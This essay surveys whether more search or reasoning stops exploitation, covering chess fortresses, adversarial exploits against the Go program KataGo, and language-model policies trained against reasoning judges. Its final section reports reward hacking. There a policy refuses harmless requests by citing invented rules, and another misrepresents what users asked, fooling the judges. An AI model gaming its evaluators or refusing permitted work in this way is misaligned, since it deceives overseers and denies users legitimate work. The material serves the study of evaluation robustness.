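A program may be able to detect a fortress from its evaluations alone. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) observe that the evaluation of a won position usually rises as the search deepens, because the program finds ways to make progress. A fortress allows no progress, so the evaluation stops changing beyond some depth.

Guid and Bratko's main example is a position from Petrosian's 1970 game against Hazai. Black was losing and offered his queen as a trap. White took it, which left him with a queen against a bishop but no way through. In 2012 the leading programs all took the queen as well. Rybka's evaluation of the resulting fortress stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. Guid and Bratko then ran Rybka and another leading program, Houdini, on twelve fortresses from an endgame manual, and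 both programs' evaluations levelled off in all twelve.

The same pattern can appear when the program has missed a win. In one position that looks like a fortress, White wins by giving up two of the three remaining white pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice at any depth up to 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact value for every move, which takes much longer, it ranked the sacrifice first from 17 plies on. Rybka had missed the win because of how it divided up its search, so this was a horizon error.

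An older version of Rybka gave flat evaluations even with king and rook against king, one of the simplest wins in chess. When it searched four or more plies, it rated every winning position at 4.92. This gave it no basis for choosing moves that led towards checkmate, and at ten plies it failed to win 19 of 100 games. At two plies its ratings still varied, and it won every game. A flat evaluation therefore shows only that the search has found no progress, and Guid and Bratko did not measure how often their test would misclassify a win as a fortress.

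Programmers who try to use the idea also have to decide how much a score can change and still count as flat. A contributor to the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling* points out that scores drift a little even in dead positions, as pieces move to slightly better squares, and proposes counting only a rise of half a pawn over ten moves as progress. The contributor also thinks there are too many types of fortress to describe them all in an evaluation function.

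A winning advantage in chess should lead to progress, so an evaluation that stays flat as the engine searches deeper is suspicious. A flat score would be weaker evidence of error in a judge, because a good essay should get the same score on a second reading.

Strong programs continued to misjudge fortresses into the 2020s. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer championship game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, which was using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Leela was losing but managed to build a fortress, though it may have just preferred the position to lines that lost faster, without understanding that it was a fortress. Even after examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish put itself 7 pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above 3 pawns for over 100 moves. An evaluation of 3 normally means a chance of winning above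 99%, but the game ended in a draw.

### Closed positions as a strategy against computers

Strong human players knew about this weakness long before, and used it by locking the pawns, avoiding tactics and playing slow plans. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. Mueller (2002), in *Deep Fritz (2741)*, expected him to aim for closed positions, which are hard for computers to understand. Kramnik also had a copy of the program to practise against for several months before the match.

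Kramnik won the second and third games. In the second, Fritz moved a bishop back to its original square on move 12. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002), Fritz calculated that Kramnik's best reply was to retreat a knight, after which Fritz would repeat moves and draw. This was probably an evaluation error, since Fritz must have rated Kramnik's better moves too low to predict them. Later in the game, Fritz defended with tactics that shocked Kramnik, but he dealt with them successfully.

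The third game looks more like a horizon error. ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002) describes Kramnik slowly working on a rigid pawn structure in a position without queens. He said he knew he was winning after Fritz's 19th move, and he needed 30 more precise moves to win. Fritz eventually detected that it was in trouble, but too late to respond. Kramnik then lost the fifth game through a blunder and also lost the sixth, and the match ended 4–4, according to ChessBase's final report.

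The clearest evaluation error in these matches occurred in Garry Kasparov's win against X3D Fritz on 16 November 2003. Kasparov closed the position with a pawn move on move 6, and Fritz helped him lock it further. Mueller (2003) explains in *Kasparov,G (2830)* that Fritz, playing Black, needed to push the pawn in front of its king's bishop but never moved it and shuffled its pieces instead. Mueller wonders whether the programmers had discouraged Fritz from weakening its king's position. According to ChessBase's report, Fritz still evaluated itself as only about a pawn and a half behind when its team resigned on move 45.

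By then the search horizon mattered too. In the sample line that ChessBase gives from the final position, White needs 16 plies to break through and a few more to promote a pawn, so a deeper search would have shown that the game was lost. But Black needed to make the pawn push more than 20 moves earlier. A search that could not reach that far ahead would have chosen it only if the evaluation function accounted for the need for counterplay.

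Hikaru Nakamura exploited a fortress to beat Rybka in a 2008 blitz game with three minutes per player. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let Rybka push its pawns until the position was completely blocked, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka evaluated its position as winning but could not get through. As the 50-move draw approached, Rybka avoided it with a pawn advance that opened the position, and Nakamura eventually won in 271 moves. The underlying error was in Rybka's evaluation, though it was also very short of time by the end.

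Here, looking ahead turned a draw into a loss. Suppose a program scores its position as 3 pawns ahead, and its search finds that the game will be a draw unless it gives up a pawn. It scores a draw as zero and the position after the sacrifice as 2 pawns ahead, so it gives up the pawn. In a fortress, the 3-pawn lead was never worth anything, so the program gets nothing in return. A program whose search did not reach the draw might have kept shuffling its pieces and drawn.

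Another team had exploited the same error during the 2007 world championship in Mexico, where Rybka played a match against the program Zappa, both on eight-core machines. Doggers, who describes the game in *What a way to win*, was standing next to the board when Rybka's operator offered a draw at around move 100. Zappa had a reliable fortress but no winning chances of its own. Zappa's operator declined because he knew that Rybka would soon sacrifice a pawn to avoid the 50-move draw. Zappa won the game, and the match by 5.5 to 4.5.

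The exploit was also repeatable. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) quotes a reader who watched Nakamura play very fast online games against a computer rated 3600 when his own rating there was 3300. Nakamura deliberately gave up material to set up a blockade and drew by the 50-move rule, sometimes while a piece or two behind. Under the rating formula, a player rated 300 points below an opponent should score about 15%, so every draw raised his rating. This is much like a policy earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a judge.

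### Why people stopped winning

By 2005, such successes were exceptional. In January, four of Indonesia's best players each played four programs in Jakarta, and the programs won 13 games and drew 3 (Weeks, *The Year 2005 in Review*). In June, Michael Adams, the world number seven, lost five games and drew one against Hydra, which ran on 64 linked computers (ChessBase, *Adams vs Hydra*, 2005). Kramnik then lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006), in the last major match between a human and a computer.

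In an interview with Arghandewal (2005), *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'*, Adams, who had just played Hydra, said that a program on a laptop might lose the thread completely in a closed position, while programs on powerful machines "don't make really big mistakes". Deeper search is one plausible cause of this difference, so his comment supports the view that more search removes errors rather than moving them. But Adams also said that he never managed to get a purely strategic position, so he hardly tested Hydra's play in one. He praised its opening preparation as well, which can keep a program out of closed positions without making it any better at playing them.

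Neural networks cannot explain the decline, because it came more than a decade before leading programs adopted them, but they did improve evaluation later. Klein took two positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged against AlphaZero and ran newer versions of Stockfish on them. He calls the effect of the neural evaluation, which arrived in Stockfish 12, "quite remarkable", even though the network takes more time per position. On the fortress set, Stockfish 15 scored higher in 2 minutes than Stockfish 8 did in 20, but the search had improved too, so the gain can't be attributed to the evaluation function alone.

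People also stopped trying to exploit engines' weaknesses. Chess Scotland (2005) says that Adams did not adopt an anti-computer style. He told Arghandewal he had signed the contract only a month before the match, had about a week of intense preparation with another grandmaster, and could study only 20 published Hydra games. Kramnik had his opponent's program for months, which gave him a much better chance to look for exploits. But Adams did not think more preparation would have changed much, and guessed he might have lost 5–1 instead.

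Engines still had trouble with closed positions when opponents managed to reach them. In a 2008 handicap match against the grandmaster Vadim Milov, Rybka started two games a pawn down. ChessBase's *the milov vs rybka handicap match* reports that one of these games became closed early, and that Rybka made delaying moves while Milov built a winning attack. In the two games without a material handicap, Milov drew one and lost the other. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura later used similar tactics to draw with Mittens, another chess program.

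A human who knows an exploit still has to avoid losing before it works. If a program decisively punishes 1% of a player's moves, the player gets through 60 moves unharmed about 55% of the time. If a stronger program punishes 5%, the chance drops to about 5%, even if that program misjudges closed positions exactly as before. Human wins could therefore have become rare because programs got better at punishing ordinary mistakes, even though the exploit remained.

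For the same reason, the lack of human wins is weak evidence about exploits that no human could find. People look for weaknesses they can explain, such as locked pawns. They would probably never think of an exploit that needs a long series of strange but exact moves, and they would be unlikely to carry it out. The record shows that an error can survive a very large increase in search, but not how many such errors there are.

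Chess also protects programs from some of their errors, because an opponent has to reach the misjudged position through legal moves while the program plays against them. The Penrose position, for example, would hardly ever arise in a real game. A judge lacks this protection because the policy can submit any output it is able to write.

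## Go programs that search deeply and still lose to trained exploits

The people who beat chess programs had to find the weaknesses by hand, but in Go, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to find them. The network played against a fixed copy of a superhuman program until it could win reliably, and the researchers then measured how well extra search protected the program. The chess matches could not show whether extra search still helps against an opponent that adapts, because no opponent trained against the programs for long enough.

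In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The program was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu modeled it on AlphaZero, so it combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays at about the level of Europe's top hundred players, and that with 4,096 search visits per move it plays far above any human.

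### Training against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary network, starting from random weights, against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could choose moves that relied on a blunder no good player would make. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. A policy in training usually has less information about its judge, since it receives only scores for the outputs it submits.

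A random network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very little. The adversary therefore started against an early version of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the newest version with that version's search turned off, Wang and colleagues gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

The adversary must be winning through errors particular to KataGo, because greater strength at Go cannot explain its results. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, yet amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary's opponents are treated as judges, KataGo is almost alone in rating it highly. The adversary also did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help, although a generally strong player would be expected to gain from them.

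### The passing exploit

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer-play scoring rules KataGo trained on, enemy stones inside a player's territory stop that territory from counting, even if the player could easily have captured them. The first adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and kept a small corner of its own free of KataGo's stones. KataGo passed before capturing the adversary's stones, and the adversary passed in reply and won on points.

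The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100, a chip used for training neural networks), 0.13% of what KataGo's own training used. With a little search, eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the same adversary. But the adversary won 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, which took much more computation.

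Wang and colleagues then blocked the exploit with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected program, which played ordinary Go about as well as before. Two people would normally agree to remove the stray stones, so this exploit could be dismissed as a scoring technicality. The next one is harder to dismiss because it captures a large group on the board.

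### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected program, using 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times the compute used for the passing exploit. The new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring from outside and capture it. An amateur would have captured the small group first, which is easy because it has few liberties.

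KataGo with a protective passing rule lost all 1,048 games to the adversary when it played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues ran the largest searches on KataGo without that rule, which lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, while the adversary used 600 visits.

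People can use the exploit too, so the error does not depend on a special sequence of moves. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move.

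### Why the program sees the capture so late

In games it lost this way, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

Wu has a tentative explanation for the wrong estimate, which luigi quotes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks the network has learned something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties again on each lap. Suppose a ring has four liberties and the enemy stones around it have seven. The ring will lose the race to capture, but a network that goes round twice counts eight and rates the ring as safe. This method is right more than 99.9% of the time in ordinary games, so self-play does little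 to train the network to use a better one.

Search should correct the mistake once it reaches a position where the stones have been captured. To reach one, it must follow the adversary's moves as they fill the ring's liberties, but the network rates these moves as pointless because it rates the ring as safe. When all the opponent's moves seem about equally good, Monte Carlo tree search divides its visits among them roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities. Suppose the network gives each liberty-filling move a probability of 2%, and KataGo's preferred replies all leave the ring in danger.

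| Adversary moves needed to complete the capture | Visits that reach it, of 4,096 | Visits that reach it, of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82 | 200,000 |
| Two | 1.6 | 4,000 |
| Three | 0.03 | 80 |
| Four | under 0.001 | 1.6 |

In this invented example, looking one move further ahead takes 50 times as much search. Visits that stop short of the capture return the same wrong estimate, as in a chess fortress, so they don't direct the search any deeper. A search of 4,096 visits therefore finds the capture only when it is very close. A search of ten million visits finds it perhaps two moves earlier, which is sometimes early enough to save the ring. That would fit the slow fall in the adversary's win rate, although real probabilities vary from move to move.

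### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions in which the cyclic exploit is under way. This is a mild form of adversarial training. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. After that, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000, using a slightly different ring.

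In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, added two defences of their own, and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on cyclic positions for a year. One new adversary still beat it with a cyclic attack in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games at 512 visits. In this "gift" exploit, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Wu explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, that the shape occurs in normal games and is nearly always harmless there. When he changed the repetition rule, the network's evaluations of these positions stayed the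 same.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both exploits to KataGo's training. By May, the ring-building adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift exploit's from 91% to zero wins in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then took the retrained adversary from 2023 and trained it for 293 GPU-days against the May network. It learned to build a bigger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's added training had almost entirely moved the exploitation rather than reduced it, although the new attack still used cyclic groups.

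The second defence repeated the cycle nine times. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then retrained the adversary to beat the result. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, as long as it had 256 visits. But the adversary from the ninth round, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network it started from won 66% of games against the final network when both had 4,096 visits.

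The last defence changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, entirely on its own games. They estimate that it played as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which plays worse than most amateurs and had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution was therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its mistakes.

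A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may do somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested one, and it judged recorded cyclic positions more accurately. But that test used the original adversary and its games, and KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against that adversary before they lost to a newly trained one.

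### Exploits that fade with search and exploits that persist

Some exploits mostly fail against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the network from the nine-round defence, without using any of the adversaries from those rounds. One leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while KataGo's ring forms. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its training stalled. The other passes for its first few moves and then builds a ring. Its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range.

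Tseng and colleagues describe this difference by defining inference-compute robustness as the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises with the program's own search. If there are several adversaries, they use the slowest rise. They compare this with how fast the program's win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the win rate rises much more slowly against an adversary than against the copy, search does less to correct the exploited error than to correct ordinary mistakes.

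Win rates near 0% or 100% are hard to compare directly, but converting them to Elo makes the rates of improvement clearer. A program that wins a share w of its games has a rating advantage of

400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w)).

The May 2024 network won 25% of games against the bigger ring at 4,096 visits and 44% at 65,536. Its Elo disadvantage shrank from 191 points to 42, an average of about 37 points per doubling of search.

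| KataGo network | Exploit | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at ten million | 41 |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| Nine-round defence | Final ring | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Nine-round defence | Ring with many stones open to capture | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
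| Nine-round defence | Ring after opening passes | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

KataGo's training site estimates that doubling the program's speed, and so its visits in a given time, adds roughly 150 to 250 points to its strength against other KataGo networks. Against the persistent exploits, each doubling of visits adds only between a fifth and a half of 150 points, while against the other two it adds more than it does against ordinary opponents. These comparisons are rough because each gain is calculated from two win rates and the site's estimate comes from games with only hundreds of visits. But Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat itself.

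If each doubling of search kept adding 37 points, the May 2024 network would need about six million times as many visits as 65,536 to limit its adversary to winning 1% of games. At ten million visits per hour, a single move would take more than four years.

Wu says the gift exploit fades with search because it depends on a mistake only two or three moves deep. That does not explain why two of the ring exploits also fade, since they belong to the same class as the persistent ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the persistent adversaries may have trained for longer, or that an adversary's starting point may commit it early to a fragile version of the exploit. Neither explanation fits every case. The adversary that passes at the start began from one that already worked at high visits, but it still failed at high visits.

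At 4,096 visits, the final adversary from the nine-round training won 59% of games against the nine-round defence, while the two adversaries whose training stalled won 4% and 5%. Someone who had trained only those two might have wrongly concluded that search had made the defence safe. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly learned the strategy that worked against deep search.

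Most of the later adversaries trained only against programs using about a thousand visits or fewer, because games against deeper searches took too much compute. Their results at 65,536 visits therefore show how well their exploits carry over to deeper searches than they trained against. An adversary trained at 65,536 visits might win more often, so the fall from 75% to 56% may overstate how much search helps against a fully adapted opponent.

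### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's networks have become much stronger since then. Its update log lists a larger design in May 2024 and a still larger one in April 2026. Later in 2026 the project released its first transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says they misread complicated fights less often. Training on known blind spots also continued through 2025. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that one network from outside the main project may lack some of the latest fixes, and that Go networks generally remain weaker with very large groups and races to capture.

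In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published in March 2026 but perhaps recorded earlier, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of cyclic positions it used to misjudge, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Cyclic groups vary in size, number of liberties, types of eyes and connections to other fights, and these features combine in too many ways for training to cover them all. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of nearly every combination.

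No published adversary appears to have been trained against the networks of 2025 or 2026, so their exploitability is unknown. Earlier results give little reason to assume that greater strength has solved the problem. At 4,096 visits, successive adversaries won 97%, 47%, 65% and 75% of games against KataGo's main networks from 2022 to 2024. Training budgets differed, so these win rates don't form a clean trend, but they don't show exploitation disappearing as the program improved. The new transformers are far stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues built, and may also be more robust.

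Go players still talk about the weakness. Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost to AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by pretending to be terrible at Go, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports that he thinks he would have beaten AlphaGo had he known this. But he was describing other people's discovery, and the report does not specify which program or version he meant.

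### What an attack costs

Supporters of the removal view can reply that a defence doesn't need to be perfect. Tseng and colleagues agree that their defences made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing to regain a given win rate against the retrained KataGo than to reach it the first time. If search and retraining keep making attacks harder, exploitation might eventually become impractical.

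Measured against the cost of the whole program, though, most of the attacks were cheap.

| Adversary | GPU-days, including earlier versions | Share of the program's training |
|---|---|---|
| Passing exploit | 20 | 0.13% |
| Original ring | 2,223 | 10% to 14% |
| Gift exploit | 1,865 | 6% |
| Bigger ring, against the May 2024 network | 3,671 | 9% |
| Final ring, against the nine-round defence | 7,337 | 26% |
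| Ring with many stones open to capture | 1,401 | 5% |
| Ring against the vision transformer | 2,632 | 467% |

The original ring attack has a range because there are two estimates of the compute used to train KataGo. The vision transformer is an exception because its training took only 563 GPU-days. The adversary that beat it needed 409 more GPU-days than the original ring attack.

These shares make attacking look easier than a comparison with the compute used for defence alone would, because most of a program's training goes into playing well, which its developers would have wanted anyway. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo to resist the adversaries and 5,114 to train the adversaries, about 18 times as much. Blocking a known exploit takes much less compute than finding the next one, and a defender who wants to train against the next one has to do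 that search too.

How well retraining worked also depended on how much KataGo searched. At 256 visits, the adversary that leaves many stones open to capture won over 60% of games against the nine-round defence after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, it never won more than a few percent, whereas the original had quickly become effective at high visits. Search and retraining together protected KataGo from this exploit, while retraining alone had not. Similarly, with altered images, longer reasoning helped most after adversarial training had improved the model's perception. The combination can still fail, as it did against the final ring adversary, although that adversary built on eight earlier rounds of attack.

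Deeper search increases the computing an attack needs, partly because every practice game against a deeper-searching program takes longer. When Tseng and colleagues quadrupled the hardened program's search from 256 to 1,024 visits, the attack needed slightly more than four times as much computing. The two increases are roughly proportional, but the attacker needs the extra computing only until the exploit works, while the program must do four times as much search on every move it plays afterwards.

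Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, which would require much more efficient ways of finding them. This looks difficult given Wu's point about the number of possible cyclic positions, though a network might start to generalise before it had seen them all. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary trains against it. All their final tests used a frozen program, which could not adapt to the attacker. A judge that stays fixed throughout a training run is in the same position, and the policy can keep looking for exploits until the run ends.

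## Training a policy against a judge that reasons for longer

In a close counterpart to the Go experiments with language models, researchers freeze a judge, train a policy on its scores, and repeat the run with a judge that reasons for longer before it answers. To find out whether the extra reasoning removes exploitation or only moves it, they need a measure of true quality, which nobody can compute for essays or advice.

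### A stronger judge in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by defining quality as the score from a gold-standard judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The judge compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold-standard judge. If the small model's score was higher than the judge's, they counted the difference as the small model's error.

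They measured how far training had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Under reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants for a given small model. Larger models had a lower β and about the same α. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. If α is 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 20 and raises its height from 1.4 to 5.0. But the score still falls eventually for any β above zero. If the formula holds that far out, a better judge allows more real improvement before exploitation takes over, without preventing it.

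None of these judges wrote any reasoning, and neither did those in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). That paper repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard judge and finds that a somewhat different curve fits well.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design does not account for ways a gold-standard judge may differ from what people want, or for errors that two reward models may share. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

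### Judges with and without reasoning

Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale applied the design to reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026. Their gold-standard judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, run at its highest reasoning setting. It scored about 164,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 9, and judges built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned to reproduce those scores.

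The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold-standard judge's. This second stage mostly stopped them from producing garbled or endless text, which they had done 5% to 10% of the time.

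Liu and colleagues trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on these judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, every policy ended up severely exploiting its judge. Most got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores fell. With a larger judge, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as in the 2022 curves, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent the fall either, at any of the four strengths they tried.

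Judge size seems to have helped more in Wang's arithmetic experiments. Late in training, non-reasoning judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the smallest policy's wrong answers, respectively. But those runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, so the 7B judge might also have been accepting most wrong answers by step 1,200.

Policies trained against 4B and 8B reasoning judges again earned almost the highest possible score from those judges, but this time their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, exploitation was less severe than with a non-reasoning judge of that size, but the gold scores still declined. Judging by the scores alone, one would conclude that reasoning solves the problem as long as the judge is not too small.

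### What the policy had learned

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same deceptive pattern throughout. The policy refused harmless requests by citing an invented rule and added text endorsing the refusal. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused to write it, and the gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9.

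In early trials, Liu and colleagues had seen outputs designed to win a high score, so the judges' instructions already said to treat such content as very poor. Even after they rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this particular pattern, the judge failed to detect it.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each output with one from a reference model, the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

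A second Llama policy did better there, scoring 91% on creative writing and 86% on the technical prompts. It was trained against an 8B reasoning judge that chose between two outputs instead of scoring one at a time. This policy also relied on deception, by misrepresenting what the user had asked for so that its own output seemed to fit best. Training against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, used the same way, led to ordinary exploitation with falling gold scores.

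### Reasoning effort and agreement on a test set

To find out how much the length of the reasoning mattered, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b score outputs at its low and medium settings and trained new 8B judges to imitate the shorter reasoning. They tested each judge on outputs collected before any policy training. The table gives its agreement with the gold-standard judge as Krippendorff's alpha, which is

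1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

multiplied by 100, so that 100 means identical scores and 0 means no better than chance.

| Judge | Reasoning before the score | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, with marking criteria from the gold-standard judge | None | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 8B, high effort | 982 tokens on average | 89.3 | High |
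| 14B | None | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Between those for low and high effort |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Yes, but not imitated | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, high effort | Yes | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | Yes, but not imitated | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 8B, low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Low, with more exploitation than at medium effort |

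A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge is a poor guide to what happens when a policy is trained against it. The 14B non-reasoning judge had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning judge, but policies exploited it, while policies trained against the 4B judge earned high gold scores. Adding marking criteria raised the 14B judge's agreement above that of every other judge in the table, but policies still exploited it. Three of the judges had agreement within 0.1 points of each other, at about 86, yet gold scores were low for one judge's policies, middling for another's and high for the third's.

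Among policies trained against 8B judges that imitated the gold-standard judge, those whose judges reasoned more got higher gold scores. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached top marks from it sooner and exploited it more severely. This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because each judge learned from different reasoning and the low-effort judge had only 125,000 examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others. A larger problem is that the high-effort policies may have scored well by deceiving the gold-standard judge, in which case the trend may show that longer reasoning made the deception carry over better.

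Reasoning alone gave little protection against reward exploitation. When Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without training it on gold scores, the policies trained against it soon received higher scores from the judge, but their gold scores improved very little.

### Errors that judges share

The training judge's total error on an output can be split in two. If J is its score, J_gold the gold score and V the true quality, then

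J − V = (J − J_gold) + (J_gold − V).

An experiment with a gold-standard judge measures only J − J_gold. Suppose a refusal to write an essay is worth 1 out of 9. If a non-reasoning judge gives it 9 and the gold-standard judge gives it 1, the measured error is 8. If both give it 9, the measured error is zero, but the true error is still 8. For the policy that Liu and colleagues inspected, exploitation had moved from errors that only the training judge made to errors that the gold-standard judge made too.

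Zhou explains why adding more judges does little against shared errors. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look implausible, and each of three judges accepts 20% of them. The other half look plausible, and each judge accepts 90%. Each judge accepts 55% of wrong answers overall. All three accept 37% of wrong answers (the average of 0.2³ and 0.9³), compared with 17% (0.55³) if their mistakes were unrelated. If the policy learns to write only plausible wrong answers, all three accept 73% of them.

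Zhou saw the same kind of rise when training a policy against three judges from different model families at once. The share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted went from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after.

Exploits may also transfer better to other judges when they come from training against a stronger judge. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges and showed them to a 3B Llama judge. Answers from training against the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's acceptance rate, while answers from training against the 3B and 7B judges raised it by 7% to 36% of the largest possible increase. That would fit a gradual shift toward exploiting errors that judges share, as the errors peculiar to one judge disappear. The evidence is thin, though, and the answer parser had misread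 some correct answers from training against the 7B judge as wrong.

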